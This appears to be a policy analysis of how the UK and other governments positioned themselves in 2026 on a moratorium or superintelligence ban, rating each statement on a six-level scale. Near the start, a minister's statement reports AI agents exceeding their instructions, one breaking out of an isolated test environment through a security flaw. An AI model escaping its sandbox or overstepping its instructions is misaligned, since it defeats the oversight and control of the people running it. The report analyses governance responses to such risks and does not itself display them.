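Replying for the government, Baroness Lloyd of Effra did not say whether it favoured a moratorium. She described an approach in which existing regulators deal with AI at the point of use, and she praised AISI's testing. She came closest to answering at the end, when she set out the ambition to lead the world in developing and deploying AI and said, "This is the way that will keep us safest of all." She argued that Britain's resilience depends on being competitive.

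That follows if the danger comes from other people's AI, because a country with strong AI can defend itself better. But Hunt worried that nobody, including whoever built it, would be able to control a superintelligent system. Being ahead does not protect a country against that, and could mean it faces the problem first. Lloyd's reply rates level 1 because she did not oppose international limits, though it leans towards level 0 because she wanted Britain to speed up.

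### The refusal of September 2026

On 7 September Narayan, by then AI minister and attending cabinet, made a written statement to Parliament titled *Artificial intelligence update* (HCWS314; Narayan, 2026). He described how AI agents had exceeded their instructions over the summer, in one case by breaking out of an isolated test environment through an unknown security flaw. He wrote that established security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

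His remedies match that diagnosis and include £115 million for two programmes, on AI and biosecurity and on responding to incidents with AI agents, new cybersecurity guidance, and a bill to protect critical services. He did not mention halting or slowing development, but he conceded that if capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling them, the risk to public safety and national security could be significant. Twelve weeks later, AISI's directors told Burnham that this could happen on the current course.

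The next day the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The long title of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers development, deployment and operation, and provides for monitoring and control powers. The bill would also restrict precursors to superintelligence, create criminal offences with possible prison sentences, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* from Out-Law, a law firm's news service. A government that adopted the bill would be at level 5 at home and level 4 abroad, but only for superintelligence.

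The proposed ban would cover systems that can seriously damage national security through their "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This is closer to what people fear than a comparison of AI with people across a list of tasks, and it would catch a dangerous system that was poor at some ordinary task. But "circumvent" is a broad word. A good hacking agent can already get round a public body's defences, and a court would have to decide how much more than that the law requires.

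The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel presented it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers did not think the bill was the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. So when more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham on 11 September, they were in effect asking him to reverse a decision. They also asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency to build a "coalition of the willing" behind an international agreement. Stan lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among the signatories.

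The signatories came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, but their support doesn't make a ban the policy of any of them. Members of the same party disagree. The bill's sponsor and the ministers who rejected it were all Labour. Among the Conservatives, Zac Goldsmith signed the letter, while Markham had argued against a moratorium in January. The two Liberal Democrats who spoke in the Lords debate were both sympathetic to stopping superintelligence, but their views don't establish party policy.

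### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

Ministers gave fuller reasons later in the month. At the Labour conference, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in a bill "for the sake of doing a bill".

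Breese put the claim to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may train on material they own or license. If they copy anything else, the owners can sue them, but training as such is not forbidden and infringement is unlikely to be a crime. British courts have hardly tested these questions. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that it had taken place in Britain.

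Buyers is surely right. A company with enough money for licences could train whatever it liked, and a shortage of electricity is not a policy. Narayan's argument is also irrelevant to an international moratorium, which would mostly affect companies in other countries.

When asked about warnings of human extinction, he called on countries to strengthen their defences (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This phrase names no intervention and could apply to almost any subject, so it is weak grounds for level 2, though a campaigner might count it as such.

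On his way to the UN General Assembly, Burnham said that warnings from people who know about AI had made him think again, though he did not want to be a "doom-monger". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a worldwide agreement because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China. He did not say what the agreement should contain.

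In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary", the same wording used in February. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because its child labour laws had achieved little without one. He concluded that expert institutions matter more than new laws. But the factory inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce and AISI has none, so the comparison supports his critics' case at least as well as his own.

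### Why bills like Sobel's rarely become law

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher speak for ten minutes in favour of a new law. Another MP may then speak against it for the same length of time. The Commons usually allows the bill to be introduced without a vote, and this commits nobody to supporting it.

The bill then needs a second reading, the first real debate on its contents, and that is where most of them stop:

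- The Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays in a session for backbench bills.
- MPs who did well in a ballot at the start of the session have first claim on the time. Parallel Parliament notes that often only their bills get the chance to progress.
- The House works through the day's list in order until 2.30 pm. A bill that it hasn't reached by then can proceed only if nobody objects, and one MP calling out "object" is enough. Government whips often do this.
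- If the House does reach a bill, opponents can talk until time runs out, unless at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate.
- A bill that would spend public money also needs a resolution that only a minister can propose.

A date for second reading therefore does not guarantee that a bill will be debated that day. Sobel's bill was listed for 13 November. It did not become law, and on 6 December Reynolds was still rejecting calls for legislation. Because the government opposed the bill, it could have passed only through an unusual rebellion.

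Passing the bill was probably never the main aim. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that he belonged to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians seeking binding rules on the most powerful AI, and he urged the government to put AI safety on the G20's agenda. Burnham has done that, but he had other reasons to, and how much the bill contributed is unclear.

### What the select committee wants

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 11 MPs from three parties, published *Guardrails for growth*. The committee identified ten gaps in British AI policy and wants ministers to legislate on them. Under its proposals, developers would have to produce evidence of safety before releasing a model and to report incidents, and a regulator could pause or ban a model.

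A power of this kind differs from a moratorium, in which the parties halt a whole class of work without first having to show that any particular model is dangerous. The regulator would act against one model at a time, on evidence about that model, and every other developer could carry on. The committee's fourth gap concerns training and the use of models inside companies before release, so the MPs are also considering models that are not yet on sale. They have also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

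None of this is government policy yet. By convention, ministers reply to a select committee within two months, so their reply is due around mid-January 2027. Their response on the power to pause a model will be better evidence of their position than most of their speeches.

### The prime minister's position of 30 November

Burnham set out four principles before the Liaison Committee, which the Prime Minister's Office calls guardrails:

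1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham told the MPs that these experts might be embedded in the labs.
4. AI is a force for good, built for purposes such as science and medicine, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

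Burnham wants other countries to agree to these in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other governments. At home, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The November budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber-defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

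Burnham did not say whether the compact would be binding, and he did not propose to stop or slow anything. He came close to the subject when Byrne asked him about AI systems that advance faster than people's ability to keep them safe (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Burnham replied by reading from AISI's letter and setting out the principles. Byrne then asked whether the companies would accept them (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), and Burnham answered that some people in the labs had told him that "intervention is needed". Neither of Byrne's questions mentioned a pause, although Anthropic announced its delays the same day, and Burnham did not mention one when he presented his principles.

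Burnham's first principle, that people must always keep control of AI, could support a stronger position than he has taken. AISI's directors wrote that nobody has a reliable way to make sure a model does what its developers intend. If both are right, developers should presumably not build much more capable models until somebody finds a reliable way. To argue for a moratorium on these grounds, Burnham would only need to add that the danger is close enough to act on now.

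He may be waiting for better evidence of that. But AISI's directors, quoted in *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'* (Josh Self, 2026), wrote that clear proof of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

His principles also leave out the committee's most important request. They cover openness and independent checks, and Byrne was pleased to hear them echo his report, but they don't say who would "step in". That could be an engineer who shuts down a faulty agent or a government that stops a training run, and only the second would need a new law.

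### December: one question avoided and one answered

On the day Burnham spoke, the Conservative MP David Reed tabled question 48006 to the Foreign Office. He asked whether ministers had talked to the United States about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model, and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI. The exchange is in Reed and Elmore (2026), *USA: Anthropic*.

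The minister, Chris Elmore, replied on 3 December without answering either part. He mentioned that G7 foreign ministers had discussed AI safety on 9 and 10 November, almost three weeks before Anthropic's announcement. The rest of his reply repeats the four guardrails and the plans for the G20. Ruling out a halt would have taken one sentence, so the omission was probably deliberate, but it may mean only that the Foreign Office did not want to comment on American legislation.

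Reynolds was much clearer on the BBC three days later. He opposed a law to slow or regulate frontier AI and did not want independent testing before release to become a legal duty. His main fear was that Britain could lose access to the best models if it passed such a law. He added that no country could pass one alone, and that much of the race was between the United States and China. The investor Jaan Tallinn had argued on the same programme for a pause in AI training.

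Reynolds's and Burnham's positions are just about consistent. Burnham wants independent experts to check developers, which they could do by voluntary agreement, as AISI does now. But if ministers won't put the third principle into law, it is hard to see what it adds for Britain.

Reynolds's fear about access has some basis, since AISI went 17 days without new American models in September. But Britain had no AI law at the time, so not having one did not protect its access.

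### The British position on the scale

| Date | Statement | Bearing on a moratorium | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Promise of binding rules for the most powerful models | Silent | 1 |
| 29 January 2026 | Lloyd: leading in AI keeps the country safest | Silent on a moratorium, though the aim pulls against one | 1, leaning to 0 |
| 16 July | A bill on regulation for growth | Silent | 1, leaning to 0 |
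| 7 September | Narayan's written statement | Silent | 1 |
| 8 September | Refusal of the Sobel bill | Conflicts with a ban on superintelligence at home | 1 |
| 12 October | Narayan: "legislate wherever necessary" | Silent | 1 |
| 30 November | Burnham's four principles | Compatible | 1 |
| 3 December | Elmore's written answer | Silent | 1 |
| 6 December | Reynolds on the BBC | Conflicts with a British law to slow AI; leaves an international halt open | 1 |

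The UK has stayed at the same level on the scale for two and a half years, although its language has changed a great deal. Burnham now describes the danger in terms that campaigners were using in 2023, but he still proposes testing, openness and standards as remedies. The government used to discuss AI rules mainly as a domestic matter and now wants an international agreement, a change the scale does not capture. To reach level 2, Burnham would have to say that the agreement should give countries the means to slow development, which he could do in one sentence of the Manchester Compact.

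Ministers under both prime ministers have avoided saying whether Britain supports an international moratorium on frontier AI. Britain has rejected a bill to ban superintelligence and, through Reynolds, a national law to slow AI, but it has not rejected an international moratorium.

### The reasons ministers gave, and the reasons others supplied

People often attribute arguments against a moratorium to the government even though no minister has made them. Markham's and Tarassenko's arguments are the most likely to be misattributed, because one would expect a cautious government to use them.

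| Reason | Who gave it | Does it count against an international moratorium? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading in AI keeps the country safest | Lloyd, for the government | Yes, if the danger is other countries' AI; no, if it is loss of control |
| British law and infrastructure already prevent superintelligence | Narayan | No |
| No country can deal with the risks alone | Narayan and Reynolds | No, it supports one |
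| A British law could cost the country its access to frontier models | Reynolds | Only if the United States stays out |
| A new regulator could cost AISI its early access | Unnamed officials, in a Guardian report that Constantin cites | Only if the United States stays out |
| Ministers don't want to seem to overregulate a valuable industry | Hunt, guessing at their motives | Somewhat |
| Nobody could enforce it | Tarassenko | Yes |
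| Hostile states and terrorists would carry on | Markham | Yes, if they could build such systems |

Most of the ministers' own reasons are objections to Britain acting alone. If developers would respond to a national law by leaving Britain out, the natural remedy is an agreement that includes their home countries. A conditional commitment (level 3) would fully meet Reynolds's objection, since Britain would not have to do anything until the United States and China had joined. Lloyd's is the only argument from a minister that also applies to a moratorium that includes every country, and it dates from before Burnham took office.

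The government also agrees with much of the September civil society call. Three of the five conditions the signatories set for ending their moratorium are independent certification of models, disclosure of incidents, and a ban on systems that nobody can reliably control. Burnham's first three principles are largely similar, though more softly worded. But the signatories want development to stop until the safeguards exist, and Burnham would let it continue while governments negotiate them.

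The silence is partly due to the questions ministers were asked in these exchanges. Hunt asked about superintelligence, Sobel proposed a ban at home, and Reed asked what the Foreign Office had said to Washington. An MP could instead ask whether the government would support an internationally verified halt to training models beyond today's frontier if the United States and China both took part. A minister could still dodge that question, but could no longer answer that no country can act alone.

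## Finding out where other governments stand

As of early December 2026, no national government is known to have endorsed a moratorium on frontier AI or a prohibition of superintelligence. No such endorsement appears in general news coverage, and neither of the two declarations on frontier AI that groups of governments signed in the autumn calls for a halt.

This negative result is stronger for some countries than for others. If Germany or Japan had called for a halt, the press would have reported it widely. But nearly all of the UN's 193 members speak in the General Assembly's annual debate, and the press covers only a few of the speeches, so a one-sentence endorsement from a small state could easily go unnoticed. It is therefore accurate to write that no government *is known* to have endorsed a moratorium, but not that no government supports one.

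### Searching country by country

A firmer answer requires checking countries one at a time. The best places to look are the country's speech in the General Assembly debate, its foreign ministry's statements and its ministers' written answers to parliament. Searching in the country's own language helps, as does trying "pause", "halt", "slow down" and "ban" as well as "moratorium", which ministers seldom use.

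Such searches also return a lot of false positives:

- In the United States, "AI moratorium" often means a freeze on *regulating* AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate then removed by 99 votes to 1.
- Many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Six of them co-sponsored a forum in New York in September 2026 where ministers called for negotiations to begin. Such a treaty would restrict certain weapons and leave the training of frontier models alone.
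- Local moratoriums on new data centres are usually about electricity, water and land.

### The call begun by Norway and Finland

On 16 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies with arms manufacturers. If three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced, he said, "we would have stepped in" (NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), translated from Norwegian). The declaration he launched five days later with the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, asked for much less than a halt, although his remark alone could be read as support for one.

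The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the first signatories:

- **Presidents and prime ministers** of Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain
- **Foreign ministers** of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
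- **The European Commission**, through its president, Ursula von der Leyen

That makes 20 countries and the Commission. Reports of 21 or 22 countries probably come from counting names. The list has 22 names, but one is von der Leyen's and two are Finnish, because both the president and the prime minister signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), correctly gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. Aguirre mistakenly reported the 22 leaders as 22 countries. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, or another country may have signed late, since the list remains open.

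The United Kingdom was not among them. On 22 September, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that the British government was under pressure to join. Stanciuc also lists the United States, China, France, Japan and India as absent. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had signed, and only five of the G20's 19 member countries had. Both the United States and China did sign the vaguer Bletchley Declaration of 2023.

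The signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
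3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The text would not stop anyone from training a model, because the testing comes only before deployment. The request to make the tests mandatory is addressed to companies, which can't bind their competitors, so it is unclear who would impose them. The proposed institution could call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but the text gives it no power to act and doesn't specify who would set the threshold.

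The third request is still the most interesting part for supporters of a moratorium. An agreed halt would need thresholds, verification and a place for states to meet, and the signatories are willing to consider all three. But they don't say that the purpose might be to slow development. The declaration therefore rates level 1 on the six-level scale, leaning towards 2. A clause giving states the means to slow development after a threshold is crossed would have raised it to level 2.

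The signatories also "welcome the recently launched initiatives" for managing the risks of frontier technology. They do not name any, and the 20 governments probably did not all have the same one in mind. A campaigner might still take this as support for pacing, because Amodei had published his call to pace the frontier nine days earlier.

### The Paris declaration of November

France, which had stayed out in September, produced its own declaration on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

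The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which include loss of control. They also commit to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that people can compare them, and to complying with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. This text goes further than the September one in that companies that build frontier models have signed it. But it is still level 1, because its stated ambition is "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption" of AI, and a government that wants faster adoption could sign it without changing its policy.

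The Canadian and French governments published slightly different versions of the declaration. In the Canadian text, the participants agreed on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "and verification" to the same sentence. The addition commits nobody to inspections, but a moratorium would depend most on verification, so anyone quoting the declaration should say which government's version they used.

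### The United States: the president's statements

President Trump's tone on AI changed more than his position did during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Eight days later he told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) adds that Trump likened warnings about AI to those about global warming, which he also considers false.

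On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*), though he conceded that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

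His administration has been less relaxed in practice than his statements suggest. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government gets access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system has nonetheless emerged, partly because the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that same month. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot easily judge how voluntary it is.

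American policy is thus at level 1 on testing models at home and at level 0 on international limits, and the second rating is the one relevant to a moratorium.

Trump's remark about guardrails leaves a little room for a moratorium. His condition was that the United States must not fall far behind China, and a halt would meet that condition if China could be shown to be keeping to it. But he has also rejected the kind of international mechanisms that would show this, so the remark may make little difference while he is president.

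### Congress and the midterm elections

The bill that Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September would ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, Barrett reports. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the American and British efforts, neither of which has its government's support.

An American bill becomes law if both houses pass it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of those voting in each house override a veto. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed lapse then, so supporters of a ban will have to introduce one again.

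Other proposals would let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI, a power that the British MP David Reed asked ministers about in November. A law like this would put the United States at level 2, because the government would be able to halt development but would not have said that it would. It would also make an American promise to halt more believable, since other countries could see that the government had the legal means to keep it.

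The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

The result was not a clear mandate for a moratorium. Candidates campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and Transformer found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The elections also matter less for an international halt than for domestic law, because the president negotiates treaties and the Senate must approve them by a two-thirds majority, which the Democrats could not reach without Republican votes.

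### China and the autumn talks

After Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Beijing has used much the same wording since at least October 2023, when it asked developers in its Global AI Governance Initiative to make sure that AI always remains under human control, so the phrase is not a response to the year's warnings.

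Nearly everybody agrees with the phrase, too. The September call says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and Burnham's first principle is similar. People disagree about what should happen if control starts to slip. A Chinese official who says that people must stay in control has not said whether China would slow its developers down to keep it that way.

Three agreements are supposed to have come out of the autumn's talks, and the evidence for them is uneven.

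**A dialogue and an incident channel.** After a summit in September, the United States announced that it and China would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). This is the most concrete of the three. The incident channel could help prevent misunderstandings, but it does not limit anyone's AI development.

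Trump said after Shenzhen that the leaders had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), so neither side can yet be held to anything specific.

**Human involvement in military decisions.** The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, the White House put in writing that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a narrower promise but easier to rely on.

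None of these agreements, as described, would halt or slow the training of a model, set a threshold or provide for inspections. China's position is best rated level 1, but unlike the United States, China is not opposed to international bodies for AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. He presented it largely as a way to share the technology's benefits, and a body designed for that purpose would need a very different mandate to police a halt.

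### What UN bodies can do

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a separate forum where governments discuss how to govern AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the Associated Press.

In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. Borenstein says the panel warned of a "slight but real" potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, while Aguirre highlights its finding that present safeguards are "unravelling". Both accounts can be right, since safeguards can get much worse while the chance of a catastrophe stays small. But a minister who read only Borenstein's account would get a very different impression of the brief from one who read only Aguirre's.

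UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further than most governments. *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that he used his last address to the General Assembly to urge leaders to regulate AI. He wanted the world to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI". The same statement from a government would be level 2, because he was asking for the conditions that make pacing possible. He leaves office at the end of the year, and his successor may choose other priorities.

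On 23 September the Security Council heard from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. Aguirre reports that they asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The Council is the only UN body that can bind every member state on matters of security, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. So the UN could host or endorse a moratorium that both countries had already accepted, but it could hardly impose one on either of them.

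### The European Union

Von der Leyen told members of the European Parliament on 16 September that she would invite the main AI labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). That is just enough for level 2. Unlike Burnham, she treats slowing frontier development as worth supporting, although she leaves the slowing to the companies.

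Pacing in Amodei's sense lets training continue, so backing it does not amount to endorsing a moratorium. Von der Leyen speaks for the Commission, not for the EU's 27 member states. Only eight of those states were among the September signatories, and a treaty on frontier AI would need many more of them.

The EU also has a law, while most of the others have declarations. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power applies to what companies offer in Europe, so a lab in California could lose its European customers and continue training.

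### Australia, Canada and Singapore

All three prime ministers signed the September call, so its text is the best short guide to what their governments support.

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws, so the AI safety regulator proposed in November 2026 would be a considerable change. But it would not by itself bring the country closer to a moratorium, because a regulator that checks models against safety standards is still level 1, even if it can take an unsafe model off the market.

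The Canadian government's language on AI has shifted. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in 2025, said in an early speech that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", the Canadian Press reported. In November 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a declaration on the "absolute necessity" of rigorous evaluation standards. Neither statement mentions a halt. Canadian legislators who campaign for one speak for themselves and not for the government, as Sobel does in London.

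Singapore has concentrated on practical guidance. In January 2026 it published a voluntary framework for companies that use AI agents, covering matters such as who is responsible when an agent acts on its own. Singapore's voluntary guidance and its signature on the September call place it at level 1.

### When a headline goes further than the government

Headlines can overstate how much governments support slowing AI down. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) is a mild example. She announced an invitation to talks about supporting companies that were already calling for pacing, so "Von der Leyen to discuss AI pacing with labs" would have been more accurate.

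Aguirre's statement for the Future of Life Institute is titled *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. The September call mentions neither superintelligence nor a race. Aguirre evidently knew the leaders had not asked for what he wanted, because he goes on in the statement to demand a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement. Someone who read only the title would think 20 governments had moved much closer to his position than they had.

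The Voice of America headline about military AI has a different fault. It reports an agreement between two leaders based on a claim by one side's treasury secretary. The article gives this context in its fourth paragraph, but people who share the headline rarely include it.

The way to check a government's position is to find the text it published or signed and look at the verb and its object. "Explore creating an institution", "discuss how we can support" and "keep under control" are all much weaker than "halt training". It also helps to check who is speaking. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes developers rallying behind a slowdown while policymakers gave it a mixed reception, but readers could easily take "AI leaders" in the headline to include national leaders.

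### Positions on the scale

Each rating is based on the document listed in its row. Where a government has said different things, the row uses the statement most directly about international limits.

| Government | Date in 2026 | Document | Its words | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 September | Trump's speech to the General Assembly | "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" to control AI | 0 |
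| China | November | Official account of the Shenzhen talks | AI "always under human control" | 1 |
| Norway and Finland | 21 September | *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | "explore creating an international institution" | 1, leaning to 2 |
| Australia | 21 September | The same call | The same | 1, leaning to 2 |
| Singapore | 21 September | The same call | The same | 1, leaning to 2 |
| Canada | 9 November | Paris declaration, Canadian text | "rigorous evaluation standards" | 1 |
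| France | 9 November | Paris declaration, French text | "risk management and verification" | 1 |
| European Commission | 16 September | Von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament | "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" | 2, just |

Canada also signed the September call, so it could fairly share Australia's rating, but the difference between 1 and "leaning to 2" is too small to base policy on. The gap between the United States and everyone else matters much more, because most of the leading labs are American and the governments that have shown the most interest in slowing frontier development have few frontier developers.

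## Estimating what one country can change

A unilateral halt to frontier AI development can have two effects. The direct effect is the reduction in frontier work worldwide, which can be roughly estimated with simple arithmetic. A halt may also change what other governments and companies do, depending on what they want and what they expect of each other. A government without frontier developers can have some influence of this second kind through its position on a moratorium, even if its direct effect is zero.

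### How far behind the followers are

When a leading country stops, its competitors carry on from where they are. How long the halt holds back the world's frontier therefore depends largely on how far behind those competitors are.

How long a halt would delay the frontier depends on who stops. The leading American companies regularly overtake one another, so a halt by one of them would delay it by weeks or a few months. If all American developers stopped, the next best developers would be Chinese. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

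Estimates from 2026 mostly fall inside that range. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a test by the American institute in April. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for leading open models through most of 2025.

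Single results can mislead in either direction. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July after Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the best American models on sale at front-end coding, which covers the part of a program that users see. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found the same model significantly below the frontier in cyber capability. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was describing a Chinese lag of up to nine months because of American restrictions.

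At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, these lags convert into differences in time horizon:

| Lag | Months | Doublings | Leader's time horizon relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest since 2023 | 4 | 1.1 | 2.2 times |
| Average since 2023 | 7 | 1.9 | 3.8 times |
| CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 2.2 | 4.7 times |
| Late November warning | 9 | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
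| Longest since 2023 | 14 | 3.9 | 15 times |

A seven-month lag is thus about two doublings in task length. If the leader's best model can do tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, the follower's can do tasks that take about seven. These comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they miss whatever the leading labs have built but not released, and the true lag may well be longer.

### How long a leader's halt would delay the frontier

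If all American developers stopped and Chinese developers were seven months behind, the Chinese developers would take seven months to reach today's American level and then pass it, assuming they advanced as fast as the Americans would have. The frontier would stand still for those seven months and then stay seven months behind where it would have been. A halt in a country that hosts no leading developer would barely delay the frontier.

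The follower's pace could change after the halt, though. Let L be the lag in months and k the follower's new pace as a multiple of the leader's old one. The follower reaches the leader's present level after L/k months. From then on, at t months after the halt began, the frontier is late by

**L + (1 − k) × t**

| Follower's pace, k | Months until it reaches today's frontier | Delay to the frontier after two years, in months |
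|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.2 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

The usual rule that a halt by the leading country delays frontier AI by at most the follower's lag therefore assumes that the follower does not need the leader. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) dispute that assumption. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments, the use of American models in research, and distillation. They consider distillation especially important because it probably contributes a lot and is relatively easy to block.

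If they are right, a follower might close the gap quickly, since it could still copy the stronger models, and then slow down once it had no leader to learn from. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, reports that Washington and the American labs moved in November to simultaneously cut off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and model outputs. Those restrictions would lower k whether or not anyone halted.

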